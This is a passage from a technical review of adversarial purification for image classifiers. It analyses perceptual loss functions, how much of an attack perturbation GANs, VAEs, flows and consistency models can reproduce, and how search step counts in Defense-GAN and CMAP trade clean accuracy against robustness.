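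A further difficulty with matching features is that very different images can have nearly the same ones, so a small feature distance guarantees little about the picture. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its features matched those of a photograph. They used features from CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions. The features matched, but the resulting image was noise, with nothing of the photograph in it. A latent search would be less likely to end that way, because it can only output what the generator can produce.

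### Hardened versions

Several groups have tried to make feature distances harder to manipulate. R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS formula but is trained on attacked images, so that its scores stay close to human judgments under the worst perturbation found during training. When Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked both metrics at 8/255, R-LPIPS matched human judgments modestly more often than LPIPS. On distortions produced by neural networks, agreement under attack was 75.2 percent for R-LPIPS and 70.0 percent for LPIPS. Without an attack, both scored about 83 percent.

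LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its feature network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never move further than its input did. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, prove that if the features also have length 1, then

|D(x, b) − D(x + δ, b)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

for any image b, where D is one minus the cosine similarity of the features. How much this is worth depends on the attack. D runs from 0 to 2. With an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the guarantee limits the attacker to a quarter of that range. A change of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, and then the guarantee excludes almost nothing. On larger images it excludes nothing at all.

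Croce and colleagues object that both R-LPIPS and LipSim lose too much accuracy on clean images. They fine-tune CLIP on perturbed images. In one version, the training penalises the distance between the new features of a perturbed image and the original CLIP features of the clean one. A feature loss for purification should have this property, because the features of x + δ could then be used in place of the features of x.

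Repeating the grey-image experiment with hardened features produced a recognisable picture. On NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgments on high-resolution synthetic images, one ordinary CLIP model agreed with people 85.1 percent of the time without an attack and never under an attack of 4/255. The hardened version agreed 91.1 percent of the time without the attack and 71.8 percent with it. On BAPPS, the collection of 64 × 64 image patches on which LPIPS was tuned, the same hardened model's agreement fell from 74.1 to 20.3 percent under attack. Those patches are much closer in size to the images in most purification experiments, so the NIGHTS result may be too optimistic for purification.

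### The loss in CMAP

CMAP avoids learned features. Zhang and colleagues call this part of their method "perceptual consistency restoration", but the perceptual term is SSIM:

loss = (1/K) Σₖ [ ‖G(zₖ) − u‖₁ − α · SSIM(G(zₖ), u) ],

to which they add a penalty on the latent vectors. LPIPS enters only indirectly, if at all: the file name of the CIFAR-10 generator suggests that its developers used LPIPS as the distance when they trained it.

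The term is an ℓ1 norm, which is a sum, in the formula but mean absolute error in the text. They must have used the mean on CIFAR-10, because a sum over 3,072 values would make an SSIM term with a weight of 2 negligible, yet their results change a good deal with α.

The absolute error term is meant to preserve colour and brightness, and the SSIM term to recover texture and structure. When the search used absolute error alone, the images had the right colours but lacked structural detail. SSIM is also reported to make the search converge faster.

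On attacked images, a rough calculation suggests that the SSIM term also encourages the search to copy the adversarial perturbation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) measured CIFAR-10 images after PGD attacks at 8/255. The attacked images had an SSIM of about 0.965 with the clean ones and lay at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.08 from them, which implies a mean absolute error of at most 0.02. If the search has already reached the clean image exactly, copying such a perturbation would lower the absolute error by at most 0.02 and, with α = 2, lower the SSIM term by 2 × 0.035 = 0.07. SSIM would therefore account for most of the remaining reduction in the loss at α = 2, and nearly all of it at α = 10.

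Zhang and colleagues tested five values of α on CIFAR-10. Both attacks in the table are PGD with EOT, at the usual bounds of 8/255 and 0.5, so the robust accuracies are upper limits.

| α | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.2 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 85.8 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 90.9 | 68.4 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 63.7 | 81.6 |

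In the paper's table, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack falls by 11 points between α = 2 and α = 10. Standard accuracy rises by another two points between α = 2 and α = 5, then falls by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The table therefore doesn't support the statement in the paper's text that standard accuracy, like robust accuracy, starts to decline once α exceeds 2.

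Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much weight on structure reduces pixel accuracy and makes the method generalise worse to both clean and attacked images, but results on clean images don't get worse. The pattern fits better with a search that matches its input more and more closely. A closer match is harmless or helpful when the input is clean, but it brings back the perturbation when the input has been attacked. The gap between standard and ℓ∞ robust accuracy widens with each increase in α, from 7.7 points at α = 0.5 to 26.8 at α = 10.

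The table can't show that SSIM is the cause, though. A larger α also increases the whole matching loss relative to the penalty on the latent vectors, whose weight stayed fixed. And if SSIM speeds up convergence, 200 steps get further at α = 10 than at α = 1. Either effect could produce a closer match even if SSIM has no particular tendency to fit perturbations. Comparing runs at equal reconstruction error, with the penalty rescaled to match, would help separate these explanations.

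For ImageNet-100 they set α to 0.005, four hundred times smaller than on CIFAR-10. If they average the absolute error there too, the loss is close to plain absolute error.

### Distance from the clean image

In an experiment, researchers have the clean image and can measure how close a purified image comes to it. Zhang and colleagues did this for CMAP and three diffusion purifiers after a PGD attack on each. The diffusion purifiers were DiffPure; GNSP, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times; and FreqPure, a 2025 method that works on the image's frequency components. Lower squared error and LPIPS indicate a closer match, as does higher SSIM.

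| Dataset and method | Squared error | SSIM | LPIPS | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: FreqPure | 0.0017 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10: DiffPure | 0.0047 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10: GNSP | 0.0076 | 0.716 | 0.049 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10: CMAP | 0.0101 | 0.833 | 0.048 | 74.6 |
| ImageNet-100: DiffPure | 0.0040 | 0.784 | 0.066 | 28.6 |
| ImageNet-100: FreqPure | 0.0056 | 0.589 | 0.153 | 30.8 |
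| ImageNet-100: CMAP | 0.0057 | 0.847 | 0.114 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet-100: GNSP | 0.0068 | 0.644 | 0.113 | 33.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the lower a method's squared error, the lower its robust accuracy. FreqPure is closest to the clean image on every measure and has the lowest robust accuracy, while CMAP has six times FreqPure's squared error and the highest robust accuracy. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet-100, where CMAP leads on both SSIM and robustness. Four methods are too few to establish whether closer reconstructions are generally more or less robust.

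Closeness to the clean image can't be the only goal, because by that measure the best defence would be to leave the attacked image alone. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can produce a squared error of at most 0.00098. Every purified CIFAR-10 image in the table is, on average, further from the clean image than the attacked image was.

Yuezhang and Wei found the same with their own diffusion purifiers. Purification increased the images' ℓ2 distance from about 1.1 to between 2.8 and 3.6 and lowered SSIM from 0.965 to between 0.80 and 0.87, but the classifier labelled many more of the images correctly.

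Their explanation separates two things that a distance from x lumps together. Let P be a purifier with its random numbers held fixed. Then

P(x + δ) − x = [P(x) − x] + [P(x + δ) − P(x)].

The first bracket is the change purification makes to a clean image, such as smoothing it or shifting its colours. The second is what remains of the attack. A classifier can still be correct when the first bracket is large, provided the picture still shows a horse, but even a small second bracket can cause a misclassification if it points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

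Yuezhang and Wei measured how much the purifier shrinks small differences between inputs. At one noise setting, three versions of the purifier shrank them to 28, 23 and 20 percent of their original size. Against an attacker who knew the random numbers, the three versions had robust accuracies of 10.9, 23.7 and 34.9 percent respectively. The version whose outputs stayed closest to the clean images was the least robust, so distance from the clean image did not predict this order.

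Zhang and colleagues give a compatible explanation for CMAP's large squared error on CIFAR-10. They say the generator also smooths out natural noise in the photographs, which would belong to the first bracket. But some of the change must do harm, because CMAP's standard accuracy is 88.7 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for FreqPure. A squared error of 0.0101 corresponds to a typical error of about 26 steps out of 255, which is a lot of smoothing. CMAP's fairly high SSIM on CIFAR-10 also needs careful interpretation, because the search optimises SSIM directly, though against the attacked image. This optimisation can hardly explain CMAP's lead on ImageNet-100, where α is so small.

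Closeness matters to someone who wants to use the purified picture for more than classification, which is why Zhang and colleagues report it. Running CMAP on x and on x + δ from the same starting vectors and comparing the two outputs would be more useful as evidence of robustness, because the difference between them would show how much of the perturbation got through.

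## How much of a perturbation a generator can reproduce

Suppose that for every image u, the search finds the latent vector whose output is closest to u in squared error. Local minima and step counts then no longer matter, and how much of the perturbation δ remains in the reconstruction depends only on the generator's range.

### A flat range

The simplest generator multiplies z by a matrix. With k latent numbers and n pixel values, its range is a flat k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of images. The closest point in a subspace is the orthogonal projection. If P is the matrix that computes it, the reconstruction of an attacked image is

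P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ.

Px is the closest the generator can come to the clean image, and Pδ is the part of the perturbation that survives. Random noise with no preferred direction spreads its energy ‖δ‖² evenly over all n dimensions, so the projection keeps on average

‖Pδ‖² = (k/n) · ‖δ‖².

With 100 latent numbers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, about 13 percent of the perturbation's energy remains in the reconstruction. Energy is a squared quantity, so the typical pixel change shrinks to 36 percent of its original size.

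An attacker can choose δ from within the subspace instead of at random. Then Pδ = δ, and the projection removes nothing. Anyone with a copy of the generator can compute such a δ.

Projection may barely weaken an attack even when the attacker knows nothing of the defence. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score wᵀx. Gradient descent changes the weights w only by adding multiples of training images, so if those images lie in the subspace, the learned part of w does too. For weights in the subspace, wᵀPδ = wᵀδ, so the projected perturbation shifts the score exactly as much as the original did. The 87 percent of the energy that the projection removed had no effect on this part of the score. Projection helps only against sensitivity that comes from the part of the random initial weights outside the subspace, which training never changed. Photographs do not fill a flat subspace and modern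 classifiers are not linear, but the example shows why k/n doesn't measure how much of an attack's effect survives projection.

The same algebra gives the total error of the reconstruction:

‖P(x + δ) − x‖² = ‖x − Px‖² + ‖Pδ‖².

The first term is the squared representation error, and the second is the surviving perturbation. There is no cross term because the representation error is perpendicular to the subspace and the surviving perturbation lies inside it. Enlarging the subspace lowers the first term and raises the second. When k = n, the generator reproduces every clean image and every perturbation exactly.

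### Curved ranges

A neural generator has a curved or kinked range, and the nearest point in it no longer splits neatly into a picture part and a perturbation part. A general bound still follows from the triangle inequality. Let r be the representation error of the clean image. Some output lies within r of x, and therefore within r + ‖δ‖ of x + δ. The output that the perfect search picks is at least as close to x + δ, so it lies within

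r + 2‖δ‖

of x. The attacked image itself is only ‖δ‖ away from x, so the bound does not even guarantee an improvement. No better general bound exists. If the range contains x and x + 2δ, both lie equally far from x + δ, and the search may return the second, which doubles the perturbation. A flat range can never do this.

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, proved a bound of the same kind for a harder task, in which the search sees only m random weighted sums of the pixel values. If G is a network of d layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and if m is at least of the order of k·d·log n, then with high probability

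‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6r + 3‖η‖ + 2ε,

where ẑ is the vector that the search returns, η is the noise in the measurements and ε is the amount by which the search misses the best match. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), restates the theorem and treats all three effects as unavoidable.

Because the theorem covers any noise, including noise that an attacker chose, it can't show that the search removes any. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) make this criticism in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* and assume random Gaussian noise instead. Under that assumption, they show that the search reduces the energy of the noise to about k/n of its original value, the same rate as in the flat case, up to a factor that depends on the layers.

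The argument uses the fact that a ReLU network acts like a matrix as long as the same units stay active. The network's range is therefore made of flat pieces, each with at most k dimensions. Any one piece can capture about k/n of the energy of random noise. The reconstruction may fall on whichever piece fits the noise best, and allowing for this adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces.

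The theorem about the search applies to networks with random weights whose layers widen fast enough. Heckel and colleagues say that its constants are very loose. Their simpler result for autoencoders, which replace the search with an encoder, also has strict conditions. For a decoder with k latent numbers and two layers of n₁ and n₂ units, it requires 32·k·log(2n₁n₂) to be at most n. A decoder with 10 latent numbers and layers of 400 and 784 units doesn't meet this requirement, since the left side is about 4,270 and n is 784.

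They therefore also trained two autoencoders on MNIST, one with 10 latent numbers and one with 20. They added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to test digits and searched for the closest output of each decoder. Without noise, the smaller decoder had the larger error because it could not represent the digits as well. As the noise grew, the smaller decoder's error rose only about half as fast as the larger one's. These results match the two terms of the flat case, where a generator with half as many latent numbers reproduces half as much of the noise.

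No comparable result covers adversarially chosen perturbations. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, note that a short latent vector can filter out some kinds of noise because it cannot hold all the information in the image. They attacked VAEs and a VAE-GAN hybrid, trained on digits, house numbers and faces. They often found small changes to an input that made the network return a different image of the attacker's choosing.

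Their attacks went through the encoder, which the ideal search does not use. By the bound above, an ideal search would return an image within r + 2‖δ‖ of the original, so a small perturbation could not replace a well-represented picture with an unrelated one. The returned image could still contain a small change that fools the classifier.

### The price of a small range

A narrow generator loses parts of the clean image. Bora and colleagues measured how much, using a VAE with 20 latent numbers for handwritten digits and a small GAN with 100 for 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities' faces. Their search recovered images made by the generators almost perfectly. When they searched for test images that the generators had never seen, using every pixel, the remaining mean squared error was 0.005 per pixel for digits and 0.020 for faces. They attribute this to representation error. The face pixels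 ran from −1 to 1, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the face error is also 0.005, a typical error of 18 steps out of 255.

The face generator's squared error on a clean photograph is about five times the largest that a perturbation within 8/255 can cause. On digits, the attack of size 0.3 in the Defense-GAN experiments causes a squared error of up to 0.09, eighteen times the VAE's reconstruction error. Replacing an attacked digit with the nearest generated one can therefore remove far more error than it adds. Replacing a photograph under a typical attack adds more pixel error than the attack did. The classifier may tolerate this error, as it tolerates smoothing by diffusion purifiers, but the margin for error is much smaller than on digits.

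The lost detail can matter. In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019), Asim, Daniels and colleagues reconstructed faces from incomplete measurements with GANs trained on celebrity photographs. One GAN removed a man's glasses and beard. Another failed completely on darker skin tones and accessories, which are uncommon in its training data. A purifier with such a generator would make more mistakes on unusual members of a class, whether or not anyone had attacked the images.

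*Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020) points out that a GAN with attractive outputs can still be unable to closely reproduce the particular image someone wants to recover. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports a significant representation error for ProGAN, a GAN known for its realism, even on images like those it was trained on. Because the outputs are so realistic, a reconstruction can look plausible but be wrong, which in purification could mean a sharp picture of the wrong animal.

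### From small GANs to invertible flows

The table compares the number of latent numbers (k) with the number of colour values (n) for several generators. The last column is k/n, the share of random noise that the generator would reproduce if its range were flat.

| Generator | Latent numbers | Colour values | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for CIFAR-10 | 64 | 3,072 | 2.1% |
| GAN for 64 × 64 faces | 100 | 12,288 | 0.8% |
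| StyleGAN, one vector | 512 | 3,145,728 | 0.02% |
| StyleGAN, one vector per layer | 9,216 | 3,145,728 | 0.3% |
| StyleGAN, with free noise maps | about 2.8 million | 3,145,728 | 89% |
| Invertible flow for 64 × 64 faces | 12,288 | 12,288 | 100% |
| Consistency model for CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 100% |

StyleGAN, a GAN for large photographs, appears three times because the search can adjust different parts of its input. A small network turns z into a second vector, w, of 512 numbers, and the generator normally feeds the same w into each of its 18 layers. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) found that searching for a single z or w did not give reasonable results on given photographs. When they let each layer have its own vector, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, the search worked far better than they had expected.

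Abdal and colleagues' generator was trained only on human faces, but the search found recognisable matches for cats, dogs, paintings and cars. The best vectors for these pictures were 2.3 to 3.4 times as far from the average face's vector as the best vectors for human faces were. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face, which the later layers paint over.

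So the range of a generator can extend far beyond its training data, even when k/n is only 0.3 percent. In another test, parts of a face, such as the nose, were removed, and the reconstruction did not fill them in. A purifier built on this search would leave such large defects in place. The search should reproduce very fine patterns less accurately, since even the best reconstructions were slightly smooth and lacked minor details.

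Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, add that a small change to the latent vector found for such a foreign image badly distorts the picture. Images outside the training data can be within the generator's range and still correspond to latent vectors that normal generation would hardly ever use.

The search recovers the fine details once it also adjusts StyleGAN's noise maps, which are grids of random numbers that give hair and skin their texture. There are two grids at each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1,024 × 1,024, with about 2.8 million numbers in total. In *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019), Abdal, Qin and Wonka let the search choose these numbers, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 20 to 45 decibels. The typical error therefore fell from about 26 steps out of 255 to about 1.4. If the search matched an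 attacked image that closely, the result would have to contain at least four fifths of a perturbation of 8 steps per value.

The noise maps can also encode content that belongs in the latent vectors. *Landmark Enforcement and Style Manipulation for Generative Morphing* (Price, Soleymani and Nasrabadi, 2022) blended pairs of faces by averaging their latent vectors, and found that unconstrained noise maps encoded too much of each face. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) had already introduced a penalty that keeps each map close to random noise.

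Arranging the latent numbers in a grid, so that each part of the picture has its own numbers, also enlarges the range. *Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Generation* (2023) reports that a GAN with such a grid can reproduce pictures unlike its training data, including several people in one image or faces with an unusual number of parts. Many modern VAEs use grids too. The standard autoencoder for the image generator DiT shrinks each side of a picture eightfold and keeps four numbers per grid position. A 64 × 64 picture becomes 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 numbers, about 2 percent as many as its colour values. Unlike a GAN, a VAE is also trained to reproduce given images, so it should lose less of a clean photograph than a GAN with as many latent numbers.

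Invertible flows are the extreme case because they can reproduce any perturbation. In Glow, the flow that Asim and colleagues used, each step leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The unchanged half is enough to recompute the scale and shift and so undo the step. Every image therefore has exactly one latent vector, and *Generative Flows as a General Purpose Solution for Inverse Problems* (2021) calls error-free reconstruction easy to achieve. Exact reconstruction alone is useless for purification, because a perfect search returns x + δ with the perturbation intact.

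Asim and colleagues saw this when they removed Gaussian noise from faces. They minimised the squared error plus γ‖z‖², a penalty on large latent vectors. The flow reproduced the noise when γ was too small, and its result no longer matched the picture when γ was too large. With a good γ, the flow beat BM3D, a conventional denoising method, by almost 2 decibels. A small GAN did worse, and the penalty did not help it because its errors came from its limited range, which a penalty cannot extend.

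### The range of a consistency model

*Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) groups diffusion-type models with flows because both give every image some probability. In a deterministic diffusion model, the exact path from noise to image is invertible. A consistency model only approximates that path, so its range may not contain every image. But because its latent dimension k equals the image dimension n, the dimension alone does not stop it from reproducing any part of a perturbation.

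Such a model can still make perturbations harder to reach. Suppose natural images followed a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s along some direction. The exact path from noise to image would then shrink the standard deviation along that direction from 80, its value in the latent space, to s. Changing the image by a distance a in that direction would therefore require moving the latent vector by about a/s latent standard deviations.

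For a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, a is 1.74. If natural images varied in that direction with a standard deviation of 2, the latent vector would move by less than one standard deviation. If their standard deviation were only 0.1, it would have to move by about 17 standard deviations. A random draw would essentially never land that far out, but an unconstrained search could. In this Gaussian case, the diffusion model can produce any image, but some perturbations require very unusual latent vectors.

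Jia and colleagues obtained close matches with a three-step diffusion model, which suggests that a search through such models can get very near its target. CMAP's outputs are much further from the clean photographs, but CMAP penalises unusual latent vectors and stops after a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect that a search run for too long would reproduce the attacked image exactly.

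### Different generators in the same defence

In CMAP, Zhang and colleagues also compared generators by robust accuracy and on ImageNet-100. They used Projected-GAN as the GAN, a VAE from the Taming Transformers project for CIFAR-10, and a VAE from DiT for ImageNet-100. The attacks were PGD with EOT, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, and an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 on both datasets.

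| Dataset and generator | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: GAN | 45.8 | 40.8 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10: VAE | 92.8 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10: consistency model | 88.7 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet-100: VAE | 68.2 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet-100: consistency model | 61.9 | 39.9 | 54.7 |

The CIFAR-10 results for the GAN and the VAE appear at first to fit the trade-off. The GAN ruins more than half of the clean images but loses only 5 points under the ℓ∞ attack, as expected of a generator with a small range. The VAE preserves clean images best but loses 34 points.

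The GAN's small loss is weak evidence of robustness, however, because it faced a weaker attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the GAN and the classifier together, fewer than 5 percent of the attempts succeeded, so they switched to perturbations made against the classifier alone. The score of 40.8 therefore comes from an attack that ignores the defence. The failure of the joint attack doesn't show that the GAN is robust either. The search through this GAN is unstable and often ends in blurred or distorted pictures, and the joint attack may have failed only because it had to compute gradients through that search.

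Zhang and colleagues left out StyleGAN-XL, a larger relative of StyleGAN, because its many style vectors depend on one another in ways that make them hard to optimise jointly. It would have been an interesting addition, given how much StyleGAN can reproduce.

The consistency model does not fit a ranking by latent dimension. It has a full-size latent vector but loses only 14 points under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, while the VAE loses 34. This may be because the VAE has learned to reproduce its inputs and so gets closer to the attacked image in the same number of steps. The two generators are about equal under the ℓ2 attack, where the perturbations are much smaller in total, which is consistent with this explanation. But the attacks may also have worked better on one generator than on the other, since the attacker has to approximate the gradients of each search differently.

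The consistency model's clear advantage on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to ImageNet-100. There the VAE has higher standard accuracy and higher ℓ∞ robust accuracy, and the ℓ2 difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Both generators lose similar amounts under the ℓ∞ attack, 25 points for the VAE and 22 for the consistency model. The quality of the individual models may matter more here than their type, since Zhang and colleagues had to train the ImageNet-100 consistency model themselves, while the VAE was ready-made. The consistency model's standard accuracy of 61.9 percent is well below the 78.6 percent that the same classifier reaches without purification, so the model also fails to reproduce much of the content of clean images.

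### Distances between generated and attacked images

Zhang and colleagues justify their approach with the separate observation that generated images resemble clean ones much more than attacked images do. They compared 500 reference clean images with 500 each of other clean images, generated images and attacked images. The generated images were about as close to the reference as the other clean images were, and the attacked images were much further away. The result held for several generators and, on CIFAR-10, for several attacks. They conclude that the latent space matches the clean images well and that its outputs resist adversarial perturbations.

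Zhang and colleagues compare the images by features rather than pixels. To compute an image's features, they add noise to it at many levels and average the directions that a diffusion model estimates for the noisy versions. They then compare sets of features using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how much two distributions differ. The features come from a method for detecting adversarial images, so they are meant to be highly sensitive to small perturbations. The features of x and x + δ can therefore be far apart even when the images are very close.

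This test also uses random draws from the generator, which show what it usually produces. The search picks latent vectors to match a particular image, so it can find outputs that random draws would almost never produce. An invertible flow is the clearest counterexample to the stronger conclusion. Training makes its random draws look like clean images, and a good one could pass this test easily, but its range contains every attacked image.

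The test also gives the same result for ProGAN, which has a large representation error, as for diffusion and consistency models, whose latent vectors are as large as the image. It therefore cannot measure how much of a perturbation a generator can reproduce. It does support the weaker claim that attacked images are improbable as random outputs, and CMAP's penalty on the latent vectors depends on that claim.

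## How further optimisation fits the perturbation

In practice, a search stops after a limited number of steps, usually well short of the exact minimum. Samangouei and colleagues tried between 25 and 1,600 steps per start, and CMAP uses 200 or 300. The number of steps affects how much of the perturbation δ the reconstruction contains, because the search reproduces some parts of its target much sooner than others.

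### A linear example over steps

Suppose again that the generator multiplies z by a matrix. Such a matrix pairs perpendicular directions in latent space with perpendicular directions in image space. Moving z by 1 along one of these latent directions moves the image by s, the pair's singular value, along the paired direction. The directions do not interact, so one can follow the search along each separately.

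Let b be the amount of the input u that lies along one image direction, and let c be the matching latent coordinate, which starts at 0. The output along this direction is sc, and half the squared error is ½(sc − b)². A gradient step of size η is then

c ← c + ηs(b − sc),

which multiplies the remaining gap b − sc by 1 − ηs². After L steps, the output is

sc = [1 − (1 − ηs²)^L] · b.

The singular value s appears squared because it scales both the gradient in z and the change in the image that a step in z produces. The search is therefore slow along weak directions, which have a small s. The table gives the fraction of b that the search has reproduced with η = 0.5.

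| Singular value s | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 4% | 36% |

The input b is the sum of a picture part p and a perturbation part q, and the search reproduces the same fraction f of both. Its error relative to the clean image is therefore fq − (1 − f)p. If the sign of q has nothing to do with the sign of p, the squared error is on average

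(1 − f)²p² + f²q².

As f grows, the missing part of the picture shrinks and the copied part of the perturbation grows. Their sum is smallest at f = p²/(p² + q²). The best f is 99 percent when the picture part is ten times as large as the perturbation, and 10 percent when the perturbation is three times as large as the picture part.

A defender cannot choose f separately for each direction, because a single L determines it for all of them. Stopping early works well if the picture lies mostly along strong directions and the perturbation mostly along weak ones. For example, if the picture lies along directions with s = 0.3 and the perturbation along directions with s = 0.1, the search has copied 90 percent of the picture and 22 percent of the perturbation after 50 steps. After 100 steps, it has copied 99 percent of the picture and 39 percent of the perturbation.

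Along a direction with s = 1, the search fits the perturbation at the same rate as the picture. After ten steps it has copied 99.9 percent of the perturbation along that direction. Stopping sooner would copy less of it but lose the same fraction of the picture there, so no stopping time removes only the perturbation.

The defender also cannot tell from the loss when the reconstruction is closest to the clean image, because the distance to u shrinks along every direction at every step, before and after that point.

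A neural generator behaves like a matrix only near the current z, and its singular values change as z moves. The example therefore best fits the late part of a search, when the right digit or animal is already in place and the remaining steps refine it. For diffusion models, the Gaussian case from the previous section indicates which directions are strong, because there a direction's singular value is proportional to how much natural images vary along it. If the standard deviation is 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, the search needs about 400 times as many steps to reproduce the same fraction along the second.

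### Defense-GAN's step counts

The Defense-GAN experiments contain the first clear record of the failure. Samangouei and colleagues varied L with ten random starts per image. The attack was again FGSM with a size of 0.3, computed on a substitute classifier. These are the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) with a classifier trained on reconstructions:

| Steps (L) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
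|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.927 ± 0.022 | 0.796 ± 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.957 ± 0.020 | 0.852 ± 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.973 ± 0.016 | 0.895 ± 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.921 ± 0.002 |
| 400 | 0.987 ± 0.008 | 0.933 ± 0.003 |
| 800 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.932 ± 0.004 |
| 1,600 | 0.996 ± 0.001 | 0.908 ± 0.006 |

Between 400 and 1,600 steps, the error rate on unattacked digits falls from 1.3 to 0.4 percent, while the rate on attacked digits rises from 6.7 to 9.2 percent. The search was evidently still getting better at matching its target, so a failing search can't explain the extra errors on attacked digits. Samangouei and colleagues attribute them to adversarial noise that the reconstruction retains after too many steps. A second classifier, trained on ordinary digits, shows the same pattern, with accuracy under attack peaking at 0.931 at 400 steps and falling to 0.901 at 1,600.

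The decline is only 2.5 to 3 points for four times as many steps. Stopping too soon loses much more, almost 14 points for the first classifier at 25 steps. A defender with this generator who is unsure about L is therefore safer using too many steps than too few.

On Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing pictures, the evidence for a decline is weak or absent:

| Steps (L) | Standard accuracy | Under attack, trained on reconstructions | Under attack, trained on originals |
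|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.804 | 0.404 ± 0.015 | 0.391 ± 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.481 ± 0.009 | 0.422 ± 0.026 |
| 400 | 0.949 | 0.513 ± 0.010 | 0.475 ± 0.010 |
| 800 | 0.959 | 0.552 ± 0.010 | 0.464 ± 0.009 |
| 1,600 | 0.964 | 0.534 ± 0.023 | 0.495 ± 0.016 |

The standard accuracies are for the classifier trained on reconstructions. Under attack, that classifier's accuracy falls by 1.8 points between 800 and 1,600 steps, which is within the error bars, and the classifier trained on original images does best at 1,600. This experiment therefore doesn't show a decline, though a longer run might have. Clothing has more detail than digits, so the search may still have been recovering useful detail at 1,600 steps, which would offset the harm from the copied noise.

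The best L also depends on the attack. In the linear example, the best fraction p²/(p² + q²) falls as the perturbation grows, so the search should stop earlier when the attack is stronger. At 400 steps, accuracy on digits was 0.986 under an attack of size 0.1, about the same as without an attack, but 0.931 under one of size 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues warn that L and the number of restarts may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

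They also write that a larger L makes the defence significantly more robust to white-box attacks. They cite one classifier whose accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 0.947 with 25 steps to 0.988 with 200. Accuracy under the black-box attack rises over the same range because the reconstructions improve, so the white-box result is compatible with a decline at larger L. A longer search is also harder to attack with gradients, so white-box accuracy is a poor guide to how much noise the search has copied.

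### Why detection improved while classification got worse

Samangouei and colleagues used the same search to detect attacks. They flag an image u as attacked if its reconstruction error ‖G(z*) − u‖² exceeds a threshold, where z* is the latent vector at which the search stops. On both datasets, detection worked best with many steps and restarts. It worked less well for small perturbations, which the detector could catch only with more false alarms.

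So on digits, going from 400 to 1,600 steps made classification under attack worse, although longer searches generally made detection better. The linear example explains how both can happen. If u⊥ is the part of the input that lies outside the generator's range, the error after L steps is

‖G(z) − u‖² = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)² bᵢ² + ‖u⊥‖²,

where i runs over the directions inside the range. The sum is the part of the input that the search has not reproduced yet. Early on, it is large for clean and attacked images alike and varies from picture to picture, so the two groups overlap. With more steps it shrinks towards zero and leaves ‖u⊥‖², which is small for a clean image that the generator represents well. For an attacked image it includes the part of the perturbation that the generator cannot produce, and no number of steps removes that part.

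As a rough estimate, an attack of size 0.3 causes a squared error of up to 0.09 per pixel. If a flat range with 100 latent numbers for 784 pixels reproduces 13 percent of that squared error, as it would for random noise, about 0.078 remains in the reconstruction error. Bora and colleagues measured an error of 0.005 per pixel on clean digits with their VAE. A threshold between these two values would easily separate attacked images from clean ones once the search has converged.

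The remaining 0.012 or so per pixel goes into the reconstruction, typically changing each pixel value by about 0.11. This part of the perturbation lies inside the generator's range and reaches the classifier, while the detector measures the part outside the range. Further steps make the detector's measurement more precise and also bring the copied part to full strength.

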